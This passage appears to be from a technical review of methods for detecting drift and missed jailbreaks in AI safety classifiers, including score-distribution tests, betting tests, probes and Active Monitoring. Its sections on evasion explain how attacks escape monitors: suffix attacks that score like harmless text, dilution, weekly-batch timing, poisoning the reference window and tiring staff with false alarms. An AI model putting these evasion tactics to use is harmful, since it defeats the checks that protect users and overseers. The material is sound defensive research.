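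The test can be slow to detect a rise in the error rate after a filter has run well for a long time, because it tracks the average rate since monitoring began. Suppose the false negative rate is 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of five points. Even with perfect knowledge of each day's rate, the average would take another 36 days to pass 6%. One remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, false alarms come at least 100 days apart on average. Smaller increases take longer to detect under any such scheme, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for one of them the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase.

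Model labels can slightly shorten the delay before an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined the sequential test with prediction-powered inference to monitor a small model answering exam-style questions. Each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled questions, and the questions became harder from step 200. The error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The test using only true labels raised an alarm at around step 530, and the combined test at around step 500. The alarm came earlier with stronger labelling models, at around step 450 with GPT-4.1.

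In an image test, the same researchers used the monitored model's own confidence in place of a second model's labels, and the alarm still came at around step 760 instead of 790. A model's judgement of its own work can therefore be useful when true labels correct it. A safety filter may gain less than these experiments suggest, because missed attacks are much rarer than wrong exam answers.

The overall error rate is a poor one to test because, like the number of flags, it hardly changes when the filter weakens (from 0.1001% to 0.1020% on the example service). The miss rate in the group picked out by the second reader changes much more. If that group contains three quarters of the misses both before and after the filter weakens, reviewers who judge 2,000 of its prompts a day will go from finding about one miss a week to three a day. An increase could also mean that harmful traffic as a whole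 has grown, so the developer should check whether the number of harmful prompts the filter catches has risen in proportion.

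## Detecting a change in scores without labels

Human labels arrive late and cover a few thousand prompts a day at most. The classifier's scores are available immediately for every prompt, so a developer can also monitor whether their distribution is changing. If it is, the classifier's accuracy may have changed too, but someone still has to judge prompts to find out.

### Comparing current scores with a reference window

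The main monitor that Leong tested works in five steps:

1. Collect a reference window of scores from normal traffic and freeze it.
2. Keep a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. After each new score, compute a statistic that measures how much the two windows differ.
4. Set an alarm level, before monitoring begins, that the statistic rarely reaches on harmless traffic.
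5. Raise an alarm when the statistic exceeds that level.

The statistic is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Write *F*ref(*x*) for the share of reference scores that are at or below *x*, and *F*now(*x*) for the same share in the current window. Then:

- *D* = the largest value of |*F*now(*x*) − *F*ref(*x*)| over all scores *x*

If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the current ones are at or below 0.2, *D* is at least 0.35. *D* is 0 when the two windows have the same distribution and 1 when their scores don't overlap. It is sensitive to changes in the spread of the scores as well as in their average.

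The usual 5% alarm level for a single comparison of two separate windows of 100 scores is 0.192, which is too low for a monitor that repeats the comparison after every prompt. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest *D* in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. In one set-up, the level was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500, because a larger reference window is less noisy. These levels are uncertain because, with only 50 streams, the 97th percentile depends almost entirely on the two highest values.

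### Leong's 800 runs

Leong tried this monitor on four classifiers. Two were small models fine-tuned for the study, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were much larger published ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each faced five kinds of shift:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
- harmful text placed inside long, harmless conversations
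- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a computer-optimised suffix.

The experiment had 800 runs, with 20 random seeds and two window sizes. Each run used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm on a matching stream without the change.

By that standard, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change, when about 40% of the scores in the window were new. The other 13.2% of runs (106 of 800) counted as false alarms because the alarm went off before the change, on the unchanged stream, or both. All 800 shifted streams set off the alarm at some point.

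The table gives the average delay in prompts, over both window sizes.

| Kind of shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversation | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Suffix | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The kind of shift that takes longest to detect depends on the classifier. Suffixes took the longest to detect with DeBERTa but were among the fastest to detect with the two large models, where paraphrases were slow to detect. A developer who replaces the classifier should therefore also retest the monitor.

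Leong states that the study measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. At prompt 501, the traffic switches from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would still set off the alarm very quickly. In the long-conversation tests, the monitor was mostly detecting the harmless wrapping around the harmful content, because the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only wrapping in 200 of the 300 examples.

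In a smaller test that is more relevant to developers, Leong ran the monitor on 22 suffix attacks that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored most of them at about 0.01, like ordinary harmless prompts, and the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reuse the same 22 prompts, so they are weak evidence about the exact failure rate. But the problem is general, because any attack that gets past a classifier by scoring like harmless text barely changes the distribution of scores. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, so comparing two classifiers may reveal attacks that one of them misses.

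### Attacks that make up a tiny share of traffic

Real attacks are also far more diluted than in these streams. Suppose a new attack makes up a share *q* of current traffic, the reference window contains none of it, and everything else stays the same. Write *F*new for the distribution of the attack's scores. Then:

- *F*now(*x*) = (1 − *q*)*F*ref(*x*) + *q* *F*new(*x*)
- *D* = *q* × the largest value of |*F*new(*x*) − *F*ref(*x*)|

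The second factor can't exceed 1, so *D* can't exceed *q*. An attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic moves the statistic by at most 0.001, even if it scores above every harmless prompt.

For two windows of *n* scores each, the usual 5% alarm level is about 1.358 × √(2/*n*). Setting this equal to *q* gives *n* = 3.69/*q*², the smallest window in which the best case reaches that level.

| Attack's share of traffic | Largest possible *D* | Scores needed in each window |
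|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 92 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 37,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 3.7 million |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 370 million |

Even with windows of these sizes, the test may miss the attack up to half the time, because sampling noise can lower the measured gap as easily as raise it. On the million-prompt service, where harmful prompts are 0.01% of traffic, each window would have to cover a year. If the only change is that 19 more harmful prompts a day score below the threshold, raising the false negative rate from 1% to 20%, each window would have to cover 28 years.

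Longer windows also make harmless changes in traffic detectable. A comparison precise enough to detect an attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic can also detect a school class that starts using the service for homework, if the class makes up the same share. On a large service with millions of scores, a statistically significant difference gives the developer very little information, because ordinary traffic always varies enough to produce one.

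Some statistics accumulate weak evidence better than a sliding window does. CUSUM, which dates from 1954, keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their normal average and raises an alarm when the total gets high enough. In a simulation by Leong, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor with a window of 100 detected at least 80% of changes only when shifted prompts made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM reached that detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. The simulation made detection easier for both methods by starting them at the moment of the change. Even 4% is 400 times the share of harmful prompts on the example service.

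A change in scores is slightly easier to detect in the group of passed prompts that a second reader has picked out. On the example service, the rise in the false negative rate increases the misses in that group from 0.75 to 15 a day, out of 10,000 prompts. That moves *D* by at most 0.0014, and each window would still need about six months of the group's scores. Reviewers who judge 2,000 of the group's prompts a day would find three misses daily from the start.

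### Comparing embeddings and whole batches

A single score discards most of what the classifier computes about a prompt. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings instead, the long lists of numbers by which a model represents each text. It needs a measure of similarity, usually *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast the similarity falls with distance. Then:

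- MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the two windows have the same distribution, the three terms cancel, apart from noise. If the current prompts lie in a different region, they resemble one another more than they resemble the reference, and MMD² is positive. Two sets of prompts can differ in this way even when their scores are the same.

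A developer can set the alarm level from the data by shuffling the prompts between the two windows many times and recomputing MMD each time, as *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) describes. If the windows have the same distribution, the original value should look like one of the shuffled ones. This works for samples of any size, but only for a single test.

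In Leong's trial, MMD detected all 120 shifted streams in the first window it checked. Those windows contained only shifted prompts, which made the task easier than the one used to measure the delays in the table. On harmless windows, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard, based on only 30 windows each.

Dilution also shrinks MMD. When an attack makes up a share *q* of current traffic, MMD is *q* times what it would be for the attack alone, and MMD² is *q*² times as large. If the attack is 0.1% of traffic, MMD² is a millionth of its undiluted value.

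*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, addresses dilution. It cites Davies and colleagues (2026), who found that jailbreaks refined over repeated attempts get past even the strongest defences that inspect one exchange at a time. The test therefore checks whether the distribution of a whole batch of prompts differs from that of harmless traffic. It compares the main model's hidden states (its activations) and adapts to the data by searching for the features on which the batch and the harmless traffic differ most. It outputs an anomaly score for the batch and a list of those features.

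Choosing the right feature can make a small attack much easier to detect. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 of ordinary traffic has a certain feature, and every prompt in a new attack has it. A day's traffic of a million prompts would normally contain about 10 with the feature. An attack of 100 prompts would raise that to about 110, far more than chance could plausibly produce. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores needed a year of traffic in each window to detect an attack of the same size, because its noise comes from the entire distribution of scores, whereas a count of a rare feature has very little noise.

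Nobody knows in advance which feature will differ. A test that searches thousands of features will always find some that differ by chance, so its alarm threshold has to account for the search. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, the batch test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also separated the jailbreaks into two nearly unrelated groups, direct requests and requests wrapped in scaffolding. The same two groups appeared in harmless prompts, so a batch could differ from the reference just because more users had started writing elaborate prompts.

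The method requires no labelled attacks, but it does need a reference sample that contains no attacks. This requirement is hard to meet for a live service, because the developer can't check a million passed prompts for missed attacks. If an attack is equally common in the reference and the new sample, the test can't detect it. Using prompts from trusted sources as the reference would avoid this problem, but they differ from real traffic in many other ways, and the test would detect those differences too.

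### False alarms on mixed traffic

Leong measured how much the choice of reference matters. The original reference and control streams came from one dataset of harmless prompts. Leong then built a more varied stream of 3,768 harmless prompts to imitate production traffic, adding code, creative writing, multi-turn conversations and a second collection of chats. DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. DeBERTa had scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and even after Leong removed those, the rest had a noticeably different distribution of scores.

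Recalibrating the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the false alarm rate to 2.6%, but this works only while the mixture stays the same. CUSUM may be less reliable here. Its false alarm rate reached 100% in one run of the experiment but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, and Leong did not find out why the two runs differed.

### Betting tests and unlimited monitoring

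Betting tests, like the sequential test on labelled samples, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they run. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain them through a gambler who bets that traffic has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new score arrives, chooses a bet λ between −2 and 2. Let *p* be the share of reference scores at or below the new score. Then:

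- new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(*p* − ½)]

With a bet of 1, a score higher than 90% of the reference multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a score higher than only 20% multiplies it by 0.7. If traffic is unchanged, *p* averages ½ and no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, the developer sets the alarm at a wealth of 20.

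The guarantee depends on choosing each bet before seeing the score. An intermediate version of Leong's software broke this rule by using the current observation to set the bet. On simulated fair coin flips, its false alarm rate over 500 steps was 40%, while the corrected version's was 0.7%.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows the exact distribution of scores in normal traffic. The average of a real reference sample is slightly above or below the true average, and a gambler can profit from that error even when traffic hasn't changed. In Leong's simulations, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the true average was known, but up to 4.5% when the monitor estimated it from 500 scores.

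There are two ways to repair this. Liu and colleagues build on an earlier method that subtracts the largest error the reference sample is likely to have from the winnings of every bet, so a bet makes money only if the scores have moved further than that. For a sample of *n* scores, that error is about 1.358/√*n* at 95% confidence. An attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic shifts the average of *p* by at most 0.0005, so the gambler would need more than 7.4 million reference scores before any fixed bet could make money from it.

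*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) calculates the exact odds of where the next live score will land, so its test needs no penalty. The *n* reference scores divide the scale into *n* + 1 gaps. If many live scores have landed in one gap, it is probably wide, and the next score is more likely to land there. Without drift, if *N* of the first *t* − 1 live scores landed in a gap, the chance that the next one does is (1 + *N*)/(*n* + *t*). Bets that are fair at these odds keep the false alarm guarantee. In nine simulated settings, this test needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the test with the penalty to reach 80% detection.

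Kuang and Xia also prove an upper bound on the chance of detection for any test whose false alarm guarantee holds for all possible distributions. However much current traffic the test sees, a fixed reference gives only limited information about earlier traffic. In the example service, a test with 500 reference scores and a 5% false alarm limit has at most a 10% chance of ever detecting an attack that makes up 0.01% of traffic. A reference of a million scores removes this particular restriction.

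Detection also depends on what the gambler bets on. The simplest strategy is to bet on whether scores have risen or fallen, but it fails if some rise while others fall. In simulations where scores changed symmetrically around the middle, this strategy detected almost no changes in 1,000 observations, while betting on distance from the middle detected nearly all of them.

A long period without change slows detection, because the gambler must win back the wealth lost on earlier bets. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, the taxed test took a median of 24 observations to detect an immediate change and 216 to detect the same change after 4,000 observations without one. Their improved version divides the starting wealth among gamblers who begin at different times, so that one who starts right after the change has lost nothing. On a stream of images that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones,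 it detected the corruption after 51 images instead of 245. Some slowing is unavoidable for any test whose false-alarm guarantee holds for an unlimited time. Methods like CUSUM avoid it by guaranteeing only a long average time between false alarms.

That weaker guarantee is probably enough for a safety filter. The unlimited guarantee covers only alarms raised by chance while the traffic stays the same, and chance did not cause the jump to 23.4% in Leong's experiment. Leong also withdrew an earlier finding that the betting test detected weak shifts better, after discovering that the test had received a larger reference sample. With reference samples of equal size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected a shift after 27.5 prompts on average, and the betting test after 35.7.

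Betting tests can also miss harmful changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a common version that ranks each new observation among all earlier ones. When a harmful shift was present from the start, the test had no traffic from before the shift to compare it with, so the wealth didn't grow. Even when a shift came later and lowered accuracy by more than 10%, the test detected it in only a small fraction of runs.

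### Changes that escape the comparison

Some changes escape detection no matter how much data the monitor has. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies exactly which changes a detector misses when it compares two windows of data. Such a detector compares the average distributions in the two windows, so it misses any change that leaves them equal at every check.

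| Reference window | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | Those that repeat once per current window and average the same as in the reference |
| Sliding, just before the current window | Those that repeat once per window |
| Growing, with all traffic so far | Those that end before monitoring starts and leave traffic at its earlier average |

These results assume unlimited data, and therefore no noise. Hinder and colleagues confirmed them on artificial streams of 1,000 items with a current window of 100. A detector with a fixed reference of 100 items missed a repeating change. In nine runs out of ten, the lowest p-value in the stream was at least 0.28, far too high to raise an alarm. With a reference of 150 items, the detector found the same change easily.

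Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes at weekends. One-day windows of data raised alarms at weekends, while one-week windows mainly picked out the leak. Chatbot traffic also has a weekly rhythm, so a developer who uses one-week windows should avoid many false alarms.

An attacker can exploit the same effect. If the monitor compares each week with the one before, someone who sends a batch of attacks every Monday causes a difference only in the first week, because after that both weeks contain a batch. The monitor can therefore detect the attacks only in that first week, and the attacker can start with a batch too small to stand out from the noise.

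A fixed reference without attacks closes this gap, because the attacks would then have to average zero. But the monitor compares only scores, not content. While the developer collects the reference, an attacker can send harmless prompts that score the same as the planned attacks, then later replace them with the attacks. The attacker needs to control only that small part of the stream. An attacker can also send odd but harmless prompts until the staff tire of false alarms and raise the alarm threshold.

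A frozen reference becomes outdated as harmless users change their habits, so Leong recommends a rolling one for long deployments. But a rolling or growing reference gradually absorbs the attacks, which makes later ones look normal. Slow changes delay the alarm even with a frozen reference. In Leong's test, the alarm came after 94 prompts when the shift built up over 50, and after 210 when it built up over 200.

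Running several monitors at once helps, because a change goes undetected only if every monitor misses it. A developer could use both a frozen and a rolling reference, with windows of different lengths, and keep the lengths secret. Hinder and colleagues also point to detectors that search for any change within a single window, and these timing tricks don't defeat them. None of these methods helps against attacks that score exactly like the prompts around them, as most of Leong's 22 suffix attacks did on DeBERTa.

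## Estimating errors without labels

Most changes in traffic do no harm, so developers want to track the error rate without labels. Several methods are meant to do this, but each relies on an assumption about how something observable, such as the classifier's confidence, relates to whether its decisions are right. A new attack can make that assumption false.

### Why confidence can mislead

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 1% of the prompts it scores at 0.01 are harmful, 10% of those it scores at 0.1, and so on. A developer with a calibrated classifier could count its errors without labels:

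- expected misses = the sum of the scores of all passed prompts
- expected false flags = the sum of (1 − score) over all flagged prompts

But a classifier calibrated on past traffic may not be calibrated on new traffic. If 20 attacks a day get through with scores of 0.01 each, they add only 0.2 to the expected misses for that day.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how a classifier's confidence changes when its input embeddings change. They trained a simple linear classifier on a language model's embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments to imitate an update of the language model. The classifier's AUC fell from 85% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Its mean confidence (the probability it assigns to its own verdict) fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong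 verdicts had a confidence above 0.8.

The classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates and converts it to a probability. Noise can change that sum from strongly positive to strongly negative, which reverses the classification but leaves the confidence high.

A fall in mean confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 is easy to detect over thousands of comments, so an alarm for any change in confidence would probably have gone off. But using mean confidence to estimate accuracy would have given 73%, when only about 52% of the verdicts were right.

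The simulated noise may also change embeddings more than a real update would. Sahoo and colleagues say it turns each embedding by about one degree, but under their formula, random noise of size 0.02 in each of about 900 coordinates turns an embedding of length 1 by about 30 degrees. They warn that real updates may behave differently. The probes that Shire and Kim tested on real updates still ranked prompts almost as well as before.

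### Counting items near the boundary

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, count only the items about which the classifier is unsure. Margin density is the share of items close to the decision boundary, for example those with scores between 0.25 and 0.75. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the usual margin density on the training data, and how much it varies.
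2. Keep a running average of the margin density of live traffic.
3. If the average moves more than two standard deviations from its usual value, ask people to label the next batch of items.
4. Retrain the classifier only if those labels confirm that accuracy has fallen.

This works when drift changes some of the features the classifier relies on but not others. The features then support different verdicts, and the score moves towards the middle. The method therefore needs a classifier that spreads its weight over many features. When Sethi and Kantardzic tried one that relied on only a few, the method missed the drift in a set of phishing websites.

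The method was nearly as accurate with better-suited classifiers as a system that checked every item's label. The table shows results for one version of the method on four security datasets.

| Data | Accuracy, never updated | Accuracy, margin density | Accuracy, all items labelled | Items that margin density needed labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 18.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 12.6% |
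| Phishing | 86.9% | 91.7% | 92.9% | 5.3% |
| Network intrusion | 79.6% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 7.9% |

Margin density raised six alarms across these datasets, and two were false. A method that compared the distributions of all features raised twelve alarms, and seven were false.

Margin density can miss drift that carries items right across the boundary. In one artificial example, every feature changed at once and the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, while margin density moved by 5 points or less. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such changes rare in practice. However, such changes may be common for safety filters, because DeBERTa scored most of Leong's successful suffix attacks at about 0.01, far from the boundary.

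Rare attacks are also hard to detect from this count. Suppose 2,000 harmless prompts a day on the million-prompt service score between 0.25 and 0.75. That count would vary by about 45 from day to day by chance, so 19 more attacks would go unnoticed even if they all scored in that range.

### Accuracy from a confidence threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate a classifier's error rate from its confidence on each item. Using labelled data from before launch, the developer picks a confidence level *t* so that the share of items below *t* equals the classifier's error rate on that data. The share of live items below *t* is then the estimated current error rate. For example, if the classifier got 200 of 10,000 labelled prompts wrong, the developer sets *t* so that 200 of the 10,000 fall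 below it. If 500 of the next 10,000 live prompts fall below *t*, the estimated error rate is 5%.

The number of items below *t* has to match the number of errors, but the items don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. The method assumes that the two numbers will still match after the traffic changes. In tests on images and text, its estimates were typically two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points on product reviews and about 7 on toxic comments. On images of unfamiliar subtypes of known categories, the average error reached about 20 points. A new kind of jailbreak is probably closest to that last case.

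Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Suppose 10% of prompts containing encoded text are harmful, and then such prompts become twice as common. Under covariate shift, where the chance that a given prompt is harmful stays the same, 10% of them are still harmful. Under label shift, where only the overall share of harmful prompts changes, the whole increase comes from harmful prompts. The unlabelled prompts are identical in both cases, but the error rates differ, so the developer has to know or assume which kind of shift has occurred.

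The method is also sensitive to small changes in harmless traffic. Sandoval and Topcu adapted it into a continuous alarm for Llama Guard 3, and it went off on all 90 attack-free streams. The share of items below *t* was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in later harmless traffic, and the alarm accumulated this difference until the total passed the limit. A stricter setting reduced the false alarms to 8 in 90. As with labelled samples, even a correct overall error rate gives almost no information about missed attacks.

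### Regime-Conditional Verification

The methods described so far use the classifier's output, which carries little information about attacks that the classifier confidently labels safe. Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), developed by Sandoval and Topcu, uses the classifier's internal representation, the several thousand numbers from which it computes its verdict. Many safety classifiers are fine-tuned general language models, so these numbers may still encode features that don't affect the verdict.

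RCV corrects decisions as follows:

1. People or a language model label a set of prompts and answers according to the developer's written policy.
2. The developer divides the labelled items into those the classifier passed and those it blocked.
3. The developer trains one probe on each group to estimate the probability that the classifier's verdict is correct, and calibrates the two probes separately.
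4. In use, each new item goes to the probe for its verdict. If the estimated probability is below 50%, RCV reverses the verdict.

The "regimes" in the name are the two verdicts, pass and block. A wrong pass lets through a harmful item and a wrong block stops a harmless one, so the two probes detect different errors. Using two probes instead of one improved agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons.

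Sandoval and Topcu tested RCV on three published classifiers and two datasets, with GPT-5-Nano as the judge of what the policy allows.

| Dataset and classifier | Agreement with the judge | Missed harmful items that RCV caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
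| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, probes given only Llama Guard 3's score caught 22% of its misses, while probes given its internal representation caught 70%. Two classifiers had never learned the added policy clause about agreeing to help. RCV brought both to within 1.8 percentage points of their performance on familiar rules.

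Part of the improvement comes from using GPT-5-Nano as the judge, because the probes learned from its labels. Agreement with human labels rose in four of the six cases and fell in two, by 0.3 and 2.9 points. The false positive rates are also far too high for a large service. Beaver's increase on PKU-SafeRLHF would add about 70,000 false flags a day on the million-prompt service. A developer could require stronger evidence before reversing a pass, but RCV would then catch fewer misses.

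The same estimates can be used to monitor drift. RCV counts how often the estimated probability of a correct verdict falls below 50% and below 95%, separately for passed and blocked items. A CUSUM test raises an alarm if these low estimates stay more frequent than in clean traffic. An excess among passed items suggests new misses, and an excess among blocked items suggests new false positives.

To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu kept ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then added them to clean traffic one at a time, raising each category's share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. RCV raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. On this schedule, about 420 items from the new category had arrived by then. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the ordinary scores also detected the drift in all 100 runs, at a median share of 13.4%. The test raised no false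 alarms on 90 clean streams, while RCV raised 14. RCV's main advantage over this simpler test is therefore that the developer can use the probes to repair the filter.

After an alarm, the developer labels 300 fresh items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The repair passes if, compared with before the drift, the system's detection rate is no more than five percentage points lower and its false positive rate is no more than five points higher. If the repair fails, the developer adds another 300 labels and tries again, up to four attempts. The developer fine-tunes the classifier itself only after the fourth failure.

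In 100 simulated episodes, 79 repairs passed, 64 of them at the first attempt, and the median episode used 600 labels. These figures overstate how effective the repairs were. Of the 79 accepted updates, 44 caught more harm than the old probes, 27 caught the same amount and 8 caught less. The median gain was 1.4 points, which is smaller than the standard error of three to seven points for a detection rate measured on 300 items. Sandoval and Topcu tried fine-tuning on only one episode. On a larger test set, the original classifier with refitted probes also passed, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

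Repeated repairs can weaken the monitor because each one adds past attacks to its reference traffic, as a rolling window does. Two of five longer runs ended when the monitor raised no alarm for a new category. By then, earlier attacks made up 43% of the reference traffic in one run and 54% in the other.

RCV's estimates are reliable only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and drift can make them miscalibrated. The tests simulated drift using new harm categories, so they don't measure how well the probes work when attackers try to evade them.

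### Disagreement with a second classifier

A second classifier can reveal errors if it doesn't make the same ones. In one simple version, the developer trains two copies of a classifier on the same data with different random settings, and uses how often they disagree to estimate the error rate. When Garg and colleagues tried this on the toxic comments, the estimate was off by almost 17 points, compared with 7 for their own method. The copies probably shared many mistakes.

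Leong looked for individual prompts on which separate classifiers disagreed. With suffixes optimised against DeBERTa, 49 harmful prompts scored below its threshold. Leong flagged a prompt when the gap between DeBERTa's score and a second classifier's was larger than on 95% of clean inputs. Llama Guard detected 37 of the 49 attacks (75.5%) and Text-Moderation detected 46 (93.9%). Using both raised the total to 48 (98%), and adding ShieldGemma found no more. Random suffixes of the same length triggered the Llama Guard flag on only 12.2% of the prompts, so the presence of gibberish does not fully explain its detections.

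By design, this alarm also goes off on about 5% of clean inputs, or 50,000 prompts a day on the example service. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, had fewer false alarms. It rated 41 of the 49 attacks as harmful, but also 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At that rate it would flag about 7,000 harmless prompts a day on the example service, so this check is better suited to choosing prompts for human review than to blocking them.

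The second model can also fail without anyone noticing. In one of Leong's tests, three reasoning models used their entire 16-token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. The software recorded a default score for each empty answer. Developers should count a missing score as a monitor failure.

Disagreement detects an attack only if the attack gets past one classifier but not the other. In another test, Leong paired GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1, and the alarm detected 1 of 50 harmful prompts. Both models classified the content as harmful, so a filter built on either would have blocked most of it. But classifiers also agree when both miss an attack, so a low rate of disagreement is no evidence that few attacks are getting through. Attackers who know about the second classifier can sometimes get past both, so Leong recommends disagreement mainly for detecting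 attackers who don't adapt to it.

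## Searching for attacks the filter misses

The methods described so far detect new attacks only when they change a measured statistic, which an attack that is rare and looks harmless may never do. Developers can therefore also search for attacks by testing suspicious prompts, attacking their own filters, paying outsiders to attack them, and investigating people who misuse the model. A single confirmed jailbreak proves that the filter has a gap, even if it appears in very little traffic.

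### Active Monitoring

Jailbreaks vary enormously in wording, but they all get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Piet and colleagues built a detector around this. Their method, Active Monitoring, tests whether a prompt works as a jailbreak:

1. Check whether the model's answer to the user was harmful, and drop the prompt if it wasn't.
2. Have a language model separate the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it.
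3. Attach the jailbreak to ten known harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and run a model on all ten.
4. Use a harm classifier to count the different kinds of harm in the ten answers.
5. Flag the prompt as a jailbreak if the count is five or more.

The method counts kinds of harm because some prompts produce the same answer whatever request follows them. A long role-play prompt might produce a violent story for each of the ten requests, and those stories count as one kind of harm. A universal jailbreak produces answers to most of the requests, so its count is high.

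The first step saves money, since ten extra model runs for every prompt would cost too much. Piet and colleagues considered using their trained detector for this step, but it would have discarded the attacks it misses.

At a false positive rate of 1%, Active Monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, because a failed attempt usually stops at the first step. The trained detector, retrained weekly on its own predictions, missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate.

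Active Monitoring caught more than four times as many attacks as the trained detector when the attacks were unlike anything in the training data. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. Among prompts that had drawn a harmful answer, it caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN. It missed most of the rest because the language model in the second step couldn't separate the attack from the request when part of the prompt was gibberish.

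Piet and colleagues also report that, in the main dataset, Active Monitoring caught 75% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers and got past the trained detector. This is weak evidence because the trained detector missed so few jailbreaks. The published percentages are consistent with seven misses, of which four drew harmful answers, and Active Monitoring caught three of those four.

They suggest using the method to alert analysts and advise against automatically retraining a classifier on its flags, because of the false positives. If the filter on the million-prompt service misses 20 attacks a day and Active Monitoring catches 16 of them, the roughly 10,000 false flags from Active Monitoring outnumber the correct ones by more than 600 to one. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to block harmless prompts.

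Letting Active Monitoring automatically overrule the trained detector would also not be worth the extra false positives. In the study, this raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. On the example service, it would catch one more attack every ten days and add about 1,000 false flags a day.

Ten thousand flags a day is too many for analysts to read. But the second step has extracted the suspected jailbreak from each prompt, so analysts could group the flags by jailbreak and read a few from each group. A current model would probably also produce fewer flags than Mistral-7B, the small model used in the study, which sometimes answered harmful requests that contained no jailbreak.

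Active Monitoring misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because they fail on the other ten. If the answer is in code, the harm classifier may not recognise it as harmful, and the method then discards the prompt at the first step. Because the method runs after the model has answered, the first people to use a new jailbreak get what they asked for.

### Replaying known attacks

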